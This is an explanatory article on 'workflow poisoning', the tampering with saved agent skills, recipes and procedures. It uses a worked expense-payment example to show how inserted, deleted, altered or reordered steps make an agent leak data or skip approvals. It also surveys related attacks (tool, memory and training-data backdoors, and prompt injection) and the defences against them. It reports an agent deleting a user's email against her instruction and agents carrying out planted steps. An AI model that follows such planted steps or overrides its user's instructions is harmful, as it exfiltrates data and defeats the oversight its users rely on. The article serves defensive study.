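# Workflow poisoning: how tampered saved tasks and shared recipes can compromise AI agents

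## Saved workflows and how an agent follows them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, browse the web or send messages. People who repeatedly give an agent the same job usually save the procedure as a workflow, which is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent reads and follows each time. In workflow poisoning, someone writes, alters or plants a saved workflow so that an agent following it harms the person who runs it. How far such an attack gets depends a good deal on details such as where the file's text goes and what the agent can access.

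### Context, tools and permissions

A language model takes in text and produces text. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only what is in its context window, a single stretch of text of limited size. The window begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built or configured the agent. The user's request and the rest of the conversation follow. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than the text that comes after it.

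The model relies on the program around it, called the harness, to open files and run commands. The model writes a tool call, which is a short structured request for one of these actions, and the harness carries it out and puts the result into the context window. The model reads the result and writes the next tool call, repeating this until it completes the task or stops without finishing. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and goose, an open-source agent that the payments company Block developed, all work this way.

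The harness normally runs under the user's account, so the agent inherits the user's permissions. For a software developer, these include access to files, credentials, package managers, terminals and outside services, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. Some harnesses ask before risky actions, and an administrator can confine an agent to one folder. The saved workflow itself grants no permissions. Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party* that the same text can therefore have different powers on different machines, since an instruction to upload a file, for example, works only if the agent has network access.

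### A weekly expense workflow

Take an office that pays back its staff's expenses every Friday. Somebody has written the procedure down for an agent:

1. Open the receipts folder.
2. Extract the amounts.
3. Compare each amount with the 100-dollar limit.
4. Ask a manager to approve those above it.
5. Send the payment file to accounts.

Nothing is wrong with this workflow. It only requires the agent to read one folder, message one manager and send one file. But the agent probably has access to the whole mailbox and disk, because its user does.

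### The forms a saved workflow takes

The office could store these five lines in several ways. One is a goose recipe, which is a structured file. According to goose's *Recipe Reference Guide*, a recipe must have a title, a description and either instructions or an opening prompt. Optional fields hold parameters (blanks that the user fills in at the start), the choice of model, and extensions, which are the tools the recipe needs. An extension entry can contain Python code or a command that starts a program. goose's *Reusable Recipes* explains that a user can also create a recipe from a session that went well and share it as a file or a link. goose leaves the author's API keys and passwords out of the recipe, which protects the author and means that the recipient runs it with their own credentials.

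Saved as a skill, the same lines would be in a folder. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the format. A file named SKILL.md starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose, and the folder can also hold other documents or scripts. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and Codex and many other agents now read the same files.

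The table sets these two forms beside the others in common use.

| Form | Who writes it | Where it sits | Where its text enters the prompt | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goose recipe | A user, by hand or from a finished session | A local folder, a GitHub repository, or inside a link | Instructions in the system prompt; an optional prompt as the first message | Someone edits the file or the repository copy |
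| Skill | A company, a developer or a hobbyist | A folder in the project or the user's home directory, often a download from a registry | Name and description at the start of a session; the body on selection, usually as a tool result | Someone edits the folder or installs a newer version |
| Prompt template | A user or a team | An application's library or a shared document | Usually as the user's own message, with the blanks filled | Someone edits the template |
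| Project rules file (CLAUDE.md, .cursorrules) | The project's developers | The project's code repository | At the start of every session, with no selection | Any accepted change to the repository |
| Recorded or scheduled task | A user who demonstrates or describes the job once | The agent application or its scheduler | As the opening instructions of a new session, often with nobody watching | Someone edits the task or the file it points to |
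| Automation graph with a model step (n8n, GitHub Actions) | A developer or operations team | The automation server, or a file in the repository | Only at the model step, as fixed text joined with data from earlier steps | Someone edits the graph or commits a new file |
| Learned workflow | An agent or a service, from earlier runs or source material | A skill folder or a memory store | Like a skill, or as text that a search retrieves | The agent rewrites it |

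These forms overlap. For instance, a goose schedule points to a recipe, and a learned workflow may become a skill. The Hermes agent in Nous Research's *Skills System* writes procedures and saves them as skills, and the user can switch on an approval step.

The position of the text matters because models give extra weight to the system prompt. A sample file in goose's *Create a Recipe from Your Session* labels the instructions field as text "to be added to the system prompt". Block's own security staff spent some weeks attacking goose. They first tried to reach the model through calendar entries, which arrive as tool results, and got inconsistent behaviour. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* reports that a recipe gave their text significantly more control over the model. This is one team's judgement from trying both routes on one agent, and they did not measure the difference.

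The program that loads a skill determines where its body appears in the model's context. The body is usually a tool result, but trpc-group's agent framework appends it to the system message by default and offers the tool result as an option. The model may therefore give the same SKILL.md more authority in one program than in another, and the skill's author may not know which program will load it.

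### One run, from request to payment

Suppose the office keeps the expense workflow as a skill, and on Friday an employee types "do this week's expenses".

The harness found the skill at the start of the session, when it scanned a few known folders for files named SKILL.md, typically one set of folders inside the current project and one in the user's home directory. The Agent Skills guide for developers recommends a trust check on the project folders, since the project may be a stranger's code that the user just downloaded. By convention, a project's skill replaces a user's skill with the same name. This is convenient for teams, but it also means that a downloaded project can replace a procedure the user wrote, so the guide says to log a warning when this happens.

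The harness copies only the name and description from each file into the context window, which takes roughly 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. The model then compares the request with this list and decides whether any entry fits, without having seen any of the procedure. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) notes that edits to the body cannot affect this first choice, so an author who wants a skill to run more often has to change its name or description.

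The agent may not select the skill at all and may do the expenses its own way. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which 64 of 600 skills had descriptions that never triggered the skill. They also calculate that if a job needs four skills and the agent picks each independently with an assumed probability of 0.6, all four load in about 13% of runs. They have planned 20,400 trials to measure the real rates across Claude Code, Codex and two other harnesses.

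If the model selects the expense skill, it calls the file-reading tool, which loads the full text of SKILL.md into the context window. If the text refers to other files, the model can open those too. In Anthropic's example of a skill for handling PDFs, the agent reads the main file and then, because the task involves a form, opens a second file on forms. A user can also skip the selection step by typing a command with the skill's name, which makes the harness insert the text directly.

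Some harnesses store a skill's body at the start of the session. Others read it from disk when it is used, so an edit takes effect the next time the agent loads the skill. When a harness runs out of room in the context window, it shortens older parts of the conversation. The Agent Skills guide advises developers to exempt skill text from this, because an agent that has lost its instructions keeps working, but less well and without showing an error.

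The agent then lists the files in the receipts folder, opens each one, and writes the amounts into a table. It finds two amounts above 100 dollars and messages the manager for approval. Once the manager approves, it builds the payment file and emails it to accounts. Each of these steps is a tool call made with the employee's permissions, and to an outside observer each looks like something the employee did.

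How much of this the user sees varies. Before a recipe's first run, goose's desktop application shows its title, description and instructions and prompts the user to trust it. The prompt reappears only if the recipe changes. The user can then schedule the recipe to run in the background, for example every Friday at nine. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, that runs every few hours without supervision and includes an instruction to fetch a new copy of its own text whenever the website announces one.

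### Why this differs from a macro

A spreadsheet macro could do much of the expense job. A macro is a small program inside an office document, and the computer executes its commands exactly as written. A test for amounts greater than 100 gives the same answer every Friday. If a receipt comes in an unexpected format, the macro stops, or it goes wrong in the same way every time. Somebody who reads the code with enough patience can work out what it will do. (That has never stopped people from abusing macros, which have a long security history of their own.)

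The five lines of the expense workflow settle much less than a macro would. They leave open whether a receipt for 95 euros exceeds the limit, whether a hotel bill that lists two nights at 80 dollars each counts as one amount or two, what to do with a taxi receipt too faded to read, and which manager should stand in when the usual one is on leave. A macro's author would have had to decide these cases in advance. The agent decides them based on what seems reasonable in context, usually sensibly, but possibly not the same way next week. Block's staff noticed this inconsistency from the attacker's side. Instructions that worked with one model failed with another, and sometimes did not run even with the same model.

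This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, since a new receipt layout no longer breaks the process. But it also lets anyone who can write a sentence change what the agent does, without programming. And a reader of the file can only estimate its effect, which depends partly on the model, the other text in the context window and the available tools.

Parts of a skill can still run like a macro, because many skills include scripts. Anthropic recommends scripts for jobs that need the same result each time, and its PDF skill has a Python script that extracts form fields. The agent can run the script without loading it into the context window, which saves space but also means the model may execute code it has never read.

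### Why people share workflows, and how many there are

People share procedures because writing a good one takes effort and most offices handle similar expenses. Anthropic compares a skill to an onboarding guide for a new employee. Someone who knows the job writes it down once, and every agent in the company can use it. goose presents recipes as a way for a colleague to repeat a piece of work without a walk-through. Software companies have another reason to share skills. *@skills* (2026) explains that a provider can reach every agent that can run commands by publishing one command-line program and one skill, instead of maintaining a separate connection for each agent. The paper counts 138 official skills from Amazon Web Services and 92 from Google.

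Most of the sharing goes through registries, public sites where people find and install skills. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, has the best-documented growth. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk analysed 3,984 skills that it had hosted up to 3 February 2026. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings on 20 March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Yang, Ying and colleagues later collected 85,130 for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). The three teams counted in different ways, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, but the number of skills rose roughly twentyfold within the year.

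SkillsMP is far larger, with 1,640,440 skills listed on 6 June 2026 according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026). Yang and colleagues now put it at over four million skill files. But SkillsMP indexes public skill files on GitHub, so these totals mostly measure how many files people have made public. Use is much more concentrated, and Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of skills on ClawHub received 46.93% of all downloads.

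A third site, skills.sh, belongs to the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel calls it a leaderboard in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, but it serves as a registry for people who install skills. An author puts a skill in their own GitHub repository, and once people install it with the accompanying tool, it appears on the site, ranked by installations. Nobody at Vercel has to approve it first. Partner companies run automated security audits, and the site drops a skill only if it fails all of them. In *About skills.sh*, Vercel tells users that it cannot guarantee the security of every skill and encourages them to read the SKILL.md file before they install one.

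## What counts as workflow poisoning

Researchers have several names for attacks on an agent's procedures, including malicious skills, workflow hijacking and workflow invalidation, and each name covers slightly different ground. Workflow poisoning, as a general term for the attack on saved procedures, has four conditions:

1. Somebody has saved a procedure for an agent to follow more than once.
2. Somebody, possibly the same person, has put in, taken out or changed a step against the interest of whoever will run it.
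3. The agent treats the procedure as its own way of doing the job.
4. The harm comes from following the procedure faithfully.

Suppose a receipt contains an instruction to pay ten times the amount. This is prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow instructions its user did not give. The instruction is in the material the agent is processing, and the five lines of the expense workflow are unchanged.

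An agent's own mistakes don't count either. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), from a non-profit foundation for software security, describes a case in which Summer Yue of Meta asked an OpenClaw agent to review her inbox without taking any action. It deleted large volumes of email before the process was stopped. Nobody had tampered with anything, and the agent caused the damage by disobeying her instruction. A poisoned workflow causes damage when the agent follows it, so a reliable agent is more dangerous than an unreliable one.

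*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "workflow hijacking" to mean an unauthorised change to the sequence of skills an agent is supposed to run. It checks for such changes by comparing what the machine did with the intended sequence. This comparison finds nothing if the intended sequence comes from a poisoned file, because the two then match.

### Three ways in

A workflow can be malicious from the day its author publishes it. For example, someone could upload an expense assistant to a registry whose first version already sends a copy of the payments to an outside address. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* describes this route in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and lists OpenClaw's registry as one place where attackers may publish. The attacker must still get users to install the workflow, typically by imitating a name they already trust.

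Someone can also tamper with a harmless workflow after people have come to rely on it. In MITRE's ATLAS, this falls under *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, which covers attackers who compromise harmless tools that an agent already uses. In OWASP's example, an attacker takes over a trusted author's account and releases a new version, which agents with automatic updates install silently. If the expense workflow is in a shared office folder, a colleague could change it with a text editor.

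The third method of poisoning requires no edit to the workflow. Some services collect trajectories, the records of individual runs, from many agents and have a model distil them into shared procedures. An attacker who submits doctored records, such as expense runs in which no manager approves anything, may get the service to write a workflow with no approval step. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) describes an attacker who can do this through a minority of the contributing agents. The attacker also has full read and write access to the repository, and so can change workflows after they are written. The paper's threat model has no malicious author because the service writes all the workflows.

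### Four edits to the expense workflow

Li and colleagues describe four changes an attacker can make to a stored procedure: insertion, deletion, modification and reordering. Each is easy to apply to the expense workflow, which has a 100-dollar limit, a manager's approval and a payment file for accounts.

| Edit | Change to the workflow | What happens on Friday | What a reader of the altered file sees |
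|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | A new line sends a copy of the payment file to an outside address | Everyone receives the right amount, and an outsider learns who was paid what | Six lines, one of which has no part in paying expenses |
| Deletion | The approval step disappears | Claims of any size go straight to accounts | Four lines that look like a complete, simple procedure |
| Modification | The limit becomes 1,000 dollars | A 640-dollar claim needs no approval | Five ordinary lines, one with a different number |
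| Reordering | The payment step comes before the approval step | Accounts receives the file before the manager has answered | The same lines in a different order |

Only the insertion adds an instruction, so a reviewer looking for something that shouldn't be there might notice the outside address. After any of the other three edits, an honest author could have written every remaining line. Many companies do set the limit at 1,000 dollars, and some don't ask for approval at all. The reordered version is arguably the worst, because the manager still receives a request every week and the records still show an approval, though it arrives after the money has gone.

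Someone who has the original five lines, or the office's written policy, can spot all four edits in a minute by comparing it with the file. So detecting a deletion, modification or reordering depends on having something outside the file to check it against. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the difficulty to dependencies that run across the whole procedure, which nobody sees by inspecting one step at a time. An insertion does leave an extra instruction to find, but they note that it can pass as extra validation or refinement.

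Gan and colleagues give a longer list of seven forms, but the table already covers most of them. Omission, substitution and reordering each correspond to an edit in the table. A covert branch is an insertion that takes effect only in certain cases, and a changed parameter, such as the 1,000-dollar limit, is a modification. Their last form, a legitimate tool that returns corrupted output, falls outside workflow poisoning because it doesn't change the saved workflow.

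### A formal condition

Li and colleagues also give an exact condition for a successful attack. They write *w* for a correct workflow derived from honest trajectories and *w′* for the attacker's version. The attack succeeds exactly when three things are true together:

- The workflow has changed, so *w′* ≠ *w*.
- The changed version passes the verification procedure 𝒱, which gives it the value 1.
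- An agent that follows the changed version reaches a different outcome, so ℰ(*w′*) ≠ ℰ(*w*), where ℰ stands for the outcome.

The file with the raised limit differs from the original by one digit, and it passes if the office's only check is a scanner for known malware. In a week with no claims between 100 and 1,000 dollars, the same people receive the same money with the same approvals, and the condition fails. If somebody hands in a 640-dollar hotel bill the following Friday, the condition holds. One clean run is therefore little evidence that a workflow hasn't been poisoned, and ℰ has to cover the range of jobs the workflow will handle.

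An agent's outcomes also vary without any attacker. For example, it may count the two-night hotel bill as one amount or as two. A difference between two single runs may therefore be due to chance, so anyone who applies the condition to office work would need to repeat the runs.

The definition of poisoning should not include the verification clause, because that clause describes the attacker's success. A poisoned file is still poisoned if a scanner rejects it. Otherwise, whether the same file counted as poisoned would depend on how good each office's scanner was.

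**A correct result with a hidden side effect.** The inserted copy is harder to classify, because every employee still receives the right amount and the manager approves the same claims as before. If ℰ means the result the user asked for, it hasn't changed and there was no attack. Li and colleagues describe the outcomes of an attack as "incorrect or unsafe", which would include a leak. But their attack success rate counts only the tasks that the agent solved with the original workflow and got wrong with the altered one. If an office ran the expense job 40 times, paid everyone correctly and leaked 40 payment files, that rate would be zero. This matters little for their own experiments, which use maths problems, short programs and fact-checking, where almost the only thing that can go wrong is the answer.

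OWASP cites a study by Liu and colleagues that examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. Of those, 73.2% had functions hidden from the user. Attackers probably hide the harmful functions in skills that otherwise work because people uninstall a skill that fails at its job.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, use a scoring method that would catch the copy. They run agents in a simulated environment and count a trial as harmful only if a specified bad change has occurred there. Neither describing a risky action nor the quality of the agent's answer affects the score. The drawback is that someone has to decide beforehand which changes are bad, because if every difference counted, even a harmless extra log entry would count as an attack.

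**Workflows with no clean original.** Only a workflow that someone altered later has a clean earlier version to serve as *w*. If the expense assistant was malicious in version one, there is no *w* to compare it with. For a learned workflow, *w* is whatever the service would have written without the doctored records, and nobody has a copy of that.

One substitute is the workflow's stated purpose. OWASP includes commands that go beyond a skill's stated function among its signs of malicious behaviour, and sending payments to a stranger clearly goes beyond paying expenses. But the attacker wrote the statement, and can keep it vague or mention the copying in the small print. Gan and colleagues instead take the intended workflow from a trusted channel that the attacker doesn't control, which for the office could be its own expenses policy. This is a better baseline where it exists, but people often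 download a workflow because they haven't written the procedure down.

The remaining option is to compare what the workflow does with what the user had good reason to expect, given the description, the job and any rules of their own. A workflow is then poisoned if somebody has arranged it so that, on some ordinary job, following it has effects the user did not agree to and would object to. This definition takes more judgement to apply than the formula, but it covers all three ways in and includes the case of the leaked payment file.

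### Tool, memory, documentation and model poisoning

Several other attacks can cause the same leaked file or unapproved payment. In practice, an office can tell them apart by working out what it would have to replace to end the harm, which in workflow poisoning is the saved procedure.

**Tool descriptions.** Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each tool has a description for the model to read. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term tool poisoning for malicious instructions in these descriptions, which users often see only in simplified form. It described the attack as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. CrowdStrike's *AI Tool Poisoning* (2026) extends the term to misleading usage examples and to input definitions that permit more than they should.

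A tool description explains what a tool does, whereas a workflow sets out how to do a job. A poisoned tool description can affect an agent that never uses the tool. Invariant Labs connected the coding agent Cursor to a trustworthy email tool and a malicious tool for adding numbers, and the malicious tool's description alone made the agent send every email to the attacker. A step planted in the body of a skill can't affect the agent until the skill loads. But the model sees the skill's name and description in every session, so malicious instructions there would work much like a poisoned tool description and could be called either tool poisoning or workflow poisoning.

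**Memory.** Many assistants store facts and preferences about their user between conversations. Microsoft defines memory poisoning as an outside party getting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into that store, after which the assistant treats them as the user's own wishes. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both this and the manipulation of a single long conversation. A poisoned memory can affect any later answer, while a poisoned workflow takes effect when the agent runs that task. The two overlap when an agent keeps learned procedures in its memory store. A poisoned workflow can also lead to poisoned memory, in which case replacing the workflow is not enough. OWASP describes malicious skills that write instructions into an agent's identity file, where they remain after the user has uninstalled the skill.

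**Documentation.** Suppose the expense workflow told the agent to look up the limit in the staff handbook, and somebody changed the handbook to 1,000 dollars. The effect would match the modification in the table, but a reviewer would find nothing wrong in the workflow itself. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes attacks of this kind, which place false information or malicious instructions where an agent's tools will retrieve them. The remedy is to correct the handbook. If the handbook contained the whole procedure and the agent followed it every Friday, the handbook would itself be the saved workflow.

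**Models.** An attacker can also put the harmful behaviour into the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin trained agents on data in which as few as 2% of the recorded runs were poisoned. When these agents encountered a particular trigger, they leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time, and further training on clean data did not remove the behaviour. Editing the expense workflow would not help, but switching to a different model would. A poisoned workflow, by contrast, can affect any model that follows it. Doctored recorded runs may serve either attack, depending on whether somebody uses them to train a model or to write a procedure.

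### Borderline cases

A skill with excessive permissions isn't poisoned if nobody has acted against the user. For example, an honest but careless author might write an expense skill that requires access to the entire mailbox because that was easier to set up than access to one folder. A later prompt injection could then reach more of the user's email. OWASP lists over-privileged skills separately from malicious ones and rates them high risk, one level below critical.

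The file rarely shows its author's intent. OWASP's scenarios for over-privileged skills include, under data exfiltration, a weather assistant that reads a file containing all of the user's API keys. Either a lazy programmer or a thief could have written that line. A reviewer should refuse the skill in either case, but intent matters more afterwards, when a registry has to choose between asking the author for a correction and removing everything else the author has published.

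The second case comes from marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft's researchers checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Free tools for making such buttons were available. The researchers counted prompts whether or not they worked. Their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot.

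A link like this has much in common with a poisoned prompt template. It stores a short procedure with one step that serves the visitor and one that serves the company, and the assistant receives both as the user's own message. But the visitor uses the link once, and it leaves behind a preference that can affect conversations on unrelated topics. Microsoft classifies this as memory poisoning, which seems right for that lasting effect. If the visitor saved the prompt as their standard way of summarising articles, it would also become a poisoned workflow.

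Two skills can also be harmless separately and harmful together. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 ClawHub skills that had each passed the team's check. Their program flagged 22.25% of the pairs for a risky combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. From a human audit of a sample of 200 flagged cases, they estimated that about 18% of the flags pointed to a real risk. A flagged pair only makes an action possible, though. When the researchers kept a harmful request fixed and varied the installed skills, the model complied most often with no skills installed.

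Xie and colleagues tested what happens when one skill's output feeds into another. When one skill found a target and a second acted on it, the harmful change occurred in up to 33.6% of trials, compared with almost none when the skills ran alone. In other tests, agents approved 27.0% of risky requests after reading advisory notes from an earlier skill, compared with 15.7% without them. In the office, a receipt-checking skill might note that a claim appears to be in order, and the expense skill might mistake the note for the manager's approval, even though neither file contains a bad line.

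Whether such a pair counts as poisoning depends on how it came about. Xie and colleagues allow for an attacker who constructs the combination and for one who only exploits an existing one. Someone who publishes both skills intending them to end up on the same machine has written one poisoned workflow and split it across two files. If two strangers each wrote a skill in good faith, nobody has planted anything, and the office has a design flaw like the careless author's mailbox access.

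## How workflow poisoning differs from prompt injection

Security researchers often call a poisoned recipe or skill a prompt injection. Block uses the term for its own attack through a goose recipe, and *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) uses it in testing attacks through skill files. The name matters because an office that has bought protection against prompt injection may assume the protection also covers saved workflows.

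### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something else, and the model followed it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL injection targets programs that build a database command by joining their own fixed text to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Developers were building GPT-3 applications similarly, by joining their own instructions to text from users.

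In these early cases the attacker typed the text into the application, a method now called direct injection. Within days of Willison's post, strangers were using it on a recruitment company's Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. An early paper by Perez and Ribeiro described how such attacks could aim to hijack the application's goal or make it reveal its hidden instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker puts instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a piece of code, without touching the application itself. For instance, when Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, text on that page could steer it even if the user couldn't see the text. The victim is now the user, who asked for something ordinary like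 a summary. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions.

### The argument for a distinction

The case for treating workflow poisoning separately has three steps:

1. Indirect injection works because an agent obeys, as an instruction, something its user meant as data.
2. People save a workflow so that the agent will obey it.
3. A defence that separates instructions from data, or protects the user's request from outside text, therefore doesn't flag a poisoned workflow by itself.

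The standard protection against SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the program's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database doesn't run the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar protection for language models, but by April 2023 he considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture they had then.

Even if someone built an agent that strictly separated instructions from data, it would stop prompt injection but not workflow poisoning. The agent would treat an office's receipts as data, so an instruction hidden in a receipt would do nothing. But it would have to treat the expense workflow as instructions in order to follow it, including any line an attacker had added to copy the payment file to an outsider. Similarly, parameterised queries don't protect a database from an attacker who rewrites the program's own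 command.

Existing skills don't have even this much separation. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill's instructions and the data it uses while running are both ordinary language, which the model processes in the same way. The paper concludes that the program running the skill has no basis for refusing to treat retrieved text as an instruction. So a skill is exposed to injection as well as poisoning, and preventing injection would still leave it exposed to poisoning.

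### When the agent has several people to obey

The first step describes typical indirect injection, but not every case. Greshake and colleagues also include attacks in which someone tricks a user into entering the malicious text, for example by getting them to paste a snippet from a website into ChatGPT with a question. The model then receives the text as part of the user's message. This resembles running a stranger's recipe, except that nobody has saved a procedure for later use.

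Ordinary work also mixes data and instructions. If an employee asks an agent to handle the requests in their inbox, the emails are both. A defence that made the agent ignore every instruction in an email would stop it from doing the job.

*MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about group chats, where an agent has to take instructions from several people. In what the paper calls cross-user poisoning, one member states a rule that sounds like a helpful policy, and the agent later applies it while working for somebody else. Separating instructions from data doesn't resolve the conflict, because it is between instructions that all seem legitimate.

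The team compared cross-user poisoning with standard prompt injection on four models from 2025, in simulated office and Slack environments. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's intended actions while serving another user's task. Standard injections succeeded in at most 3.8% of trials, while cross-user poisoning succeeded in 3% to 98%, depending on the model and environment. With Claude Sonnet 4, standard injections succeeded in 0% of trials in the office environment and 1% in Slack, compared with 77% and 98% for cross-user poisoning. An input filter designed to catch prompt injections reduced the success rate of cross-user poisoning on Sonnet 4 from 84.9% to 56.3%, averaged over three environments.

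Some of that gap may be due to the age of the injections, which followed standard templates from a 2024 benchmark. Patlan and colleagues note that developers have since added protections against common patterns. An attacker who adapted the text to each model would probably do better. The experiment also included no saved workflows, but it supports the general point that a model can resist instructions in data quite well and still have no good way to choose between instructions from apparently legitimate sources.

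A trial defence separated users rather than types of text. A small model sorted users into groups by task, and the agent saw only the relevant group's history. No attack succeeded across groups in the tests, but task completion in the Slack environment fell from 81.3% to 66.7%, and the method does not protect users from an attacker in their own group.

### How much authority a workflow needs

Users can install a workflow without agreeing to every line in it. The employee who types "do this week's expenses" wants the expenses done, but presumably doesn't want the payment file sent to an outsider. A platform could reflect this by giving a third-party workflow less authority than the user, and perhaps much less than the system prompt.

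Wallace and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to prioritize instructions in the system prompt over those from a user, and both over text that a tool returns. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) describes this ordering as brittle under adversarial prompting. The paper also distinguishes attacks through a user's prompt from attacks through skills that an agent reads to solve its task.

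Even a reliable ranking would only settle conflicts between instructions. The employee said nothing about copies of the payment file, so the planted line doesn't contradict their request. If the system prompt had a rule against sending payment data outside the company, the planted line would conflict with it, and the rule should take precedence.

*Skill-Inject* tests something close to this. Schmotz and colleagues planted instructions in skills that could be proper or harmful depending on context, such as one to back up each document to an outside server. They added a company policy to the system prompt that either allowed or prohibited the action. The prohibition generally made agents less likely to carry out the planted step, but did not stop them, and had little effect on some models. The permitted case matters just as much in the office, because copying the payment file to an outside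 address may be exactly what the workflow should do if that address belongs to the company's accountants. An agent that refuses in that case is failing at its job.

There is little clear evidence on how much the text's position matters. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) found no difference between planting an instruction in a skill's description, which the harness puts in the system prompt, and planting it in the body. In the later *Skill-Inject* experiments, adding a planted sentence to the description raised the average success rate across three models by 10.6 percentage points according to the paper's text, or 14.1 according to its table. But these agents had already received a planted instruction in the body, so the increase could come from repetition as much as from the system prompt's authority.

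A platform could therefore reduce a workflow's authority and block some harmful steps, especially those that send data outside or access unrelated files. It couldn't remove all of that authority, because the workflow needs some of it to do its job. The expense workflow has to be able to set the approval limit, so an attacker who changes that limit from 100 dollars to 1,000 is using only the authority the workflow needs.

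### What injection defences do with a skill

Several common defences depend on knowing which text is data. Some put markers around outside material or encode it so the model can recognise it. Others train the model not to follow instructions in the data section of its input, or scan that section for anything that reads like an instruction. Schmotz and colleagues argue in *Skill-Inject* that these methods do not apply to skills, because skills contain instructions by design and the difficulty is finding the malicious ones.

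A stricter defence sets the agent's sequence of actions based on the user's request, before the agent reads untrusted material. The harness then refuses any action outside that sequence. This should work well against a malicious receipt, but "do this week's expenses" doesn't specify a sequence of actions. If the harness takes the sequence from the saved workflow, the sequence will include the planted copying step, and the harness will protect that step from interference. If the harness doesn't read the workflow, the agent won't have the approval limit or know which account to use.

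In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested six prompt-injection defences on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that they assumed were benign. Three defences flagged at least 96% of the malicious skills, but also between 87% and 100% of the benign ones. The other three caught only between 12.9% and 26.2% of the malicious skills.

The low detection rates are partly due to a test that didn't suit these tools. More than half of the malicious skills carried at least part of their attack in code, which prompt-injection defences aren't designed to examine, and the researchers had joined each skill's text and scripts into one long input. However, one tool also flagged all 4,000 benign skills, which the presence of code doesn't explain. Skills are made of instructions, so a method that reacts to instructions will find them in any skill.

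Defences that look for harm work better against workflow poisoning than those that look for misplaced instructions. *SkillJect* (2026) tested a safety instruction telling the agent to refuse scripts with signs of data theft, hidden access or similar behaviour. It reports that the instruction reduced the danger from poisoned skills but didn't remove it, and that it helped most when the theft was easy to recognise. Such an instruction works equally well wherever the harmful script came from. But it probably wouldn't help if an attacker had raised the expense limit in a saved workflow, because no single action in that workflow would look like an attack.

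Deletion is the clearest reason to use separate names for workflow poisoning and prompt injection. If an attacker removes the approval step from a workflow, the change leaves no foreign instruction to detect. Guo and colleagues built their benchmark from 108 combinations of attack route, behaviour and method of insertion, all of which add something to a skill. Their results therefore don't measure how well any tool would notice a missing step.

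### Why people still call it prompt injection

A step inserted into a recipe can reasonably be called prompt injection if the term is used broadly, for any text that makes a model follow instructions its user did not give. The attacker writes the step in ordinary language, and the model acts on it, usually without the user's knowledge. Guo and colleagues use the term in this sense to distinguish malicious instructions in a skill's text from malicious code.

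The disagreement is also smaller than the names suggest. Schmotz and colleagues put "prompt injections" in the title of their 2025 paper, but they also explain there that detecting instructions in data cannot work for skills, because skills consist of instructions. They regard the attack as an especially easy kind of prompt injection. An instruction hidden in an email may need many rounds of adjustment before a model follows it, whereas an agent is already set up to follow the text of a skill.

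The two categories overlap, so an office gains little by arguing over which one an inserted line belongs to. The term "workflow poisoning" is useful mainly because it helps in choosing a defence and covers deletions and reorderings, which "injection" does not. The table compares typical cases.

| | Indirect prompt injection | Workflow poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Material the agent reads during a job, such as an email, a web page or a receipt | The saved procedure, or the records from which a service writes one |
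| Authority | The user intended none, but the model treats the text as an instruction | Whatever the user and the platform give the workflow, sometimes that of the system prompt |
| Persistence | Usually one session, or longer if the agent copies the text into its memory | Every run until somebody repairs or removes the workflow |
| People reached | Everyone whose agent reads the material | Everyone who runs the workflow, including colleagues who share it |
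| What a detector has to go on | An instruction in a place meant for data | One instruction among many, or a step that is missing |
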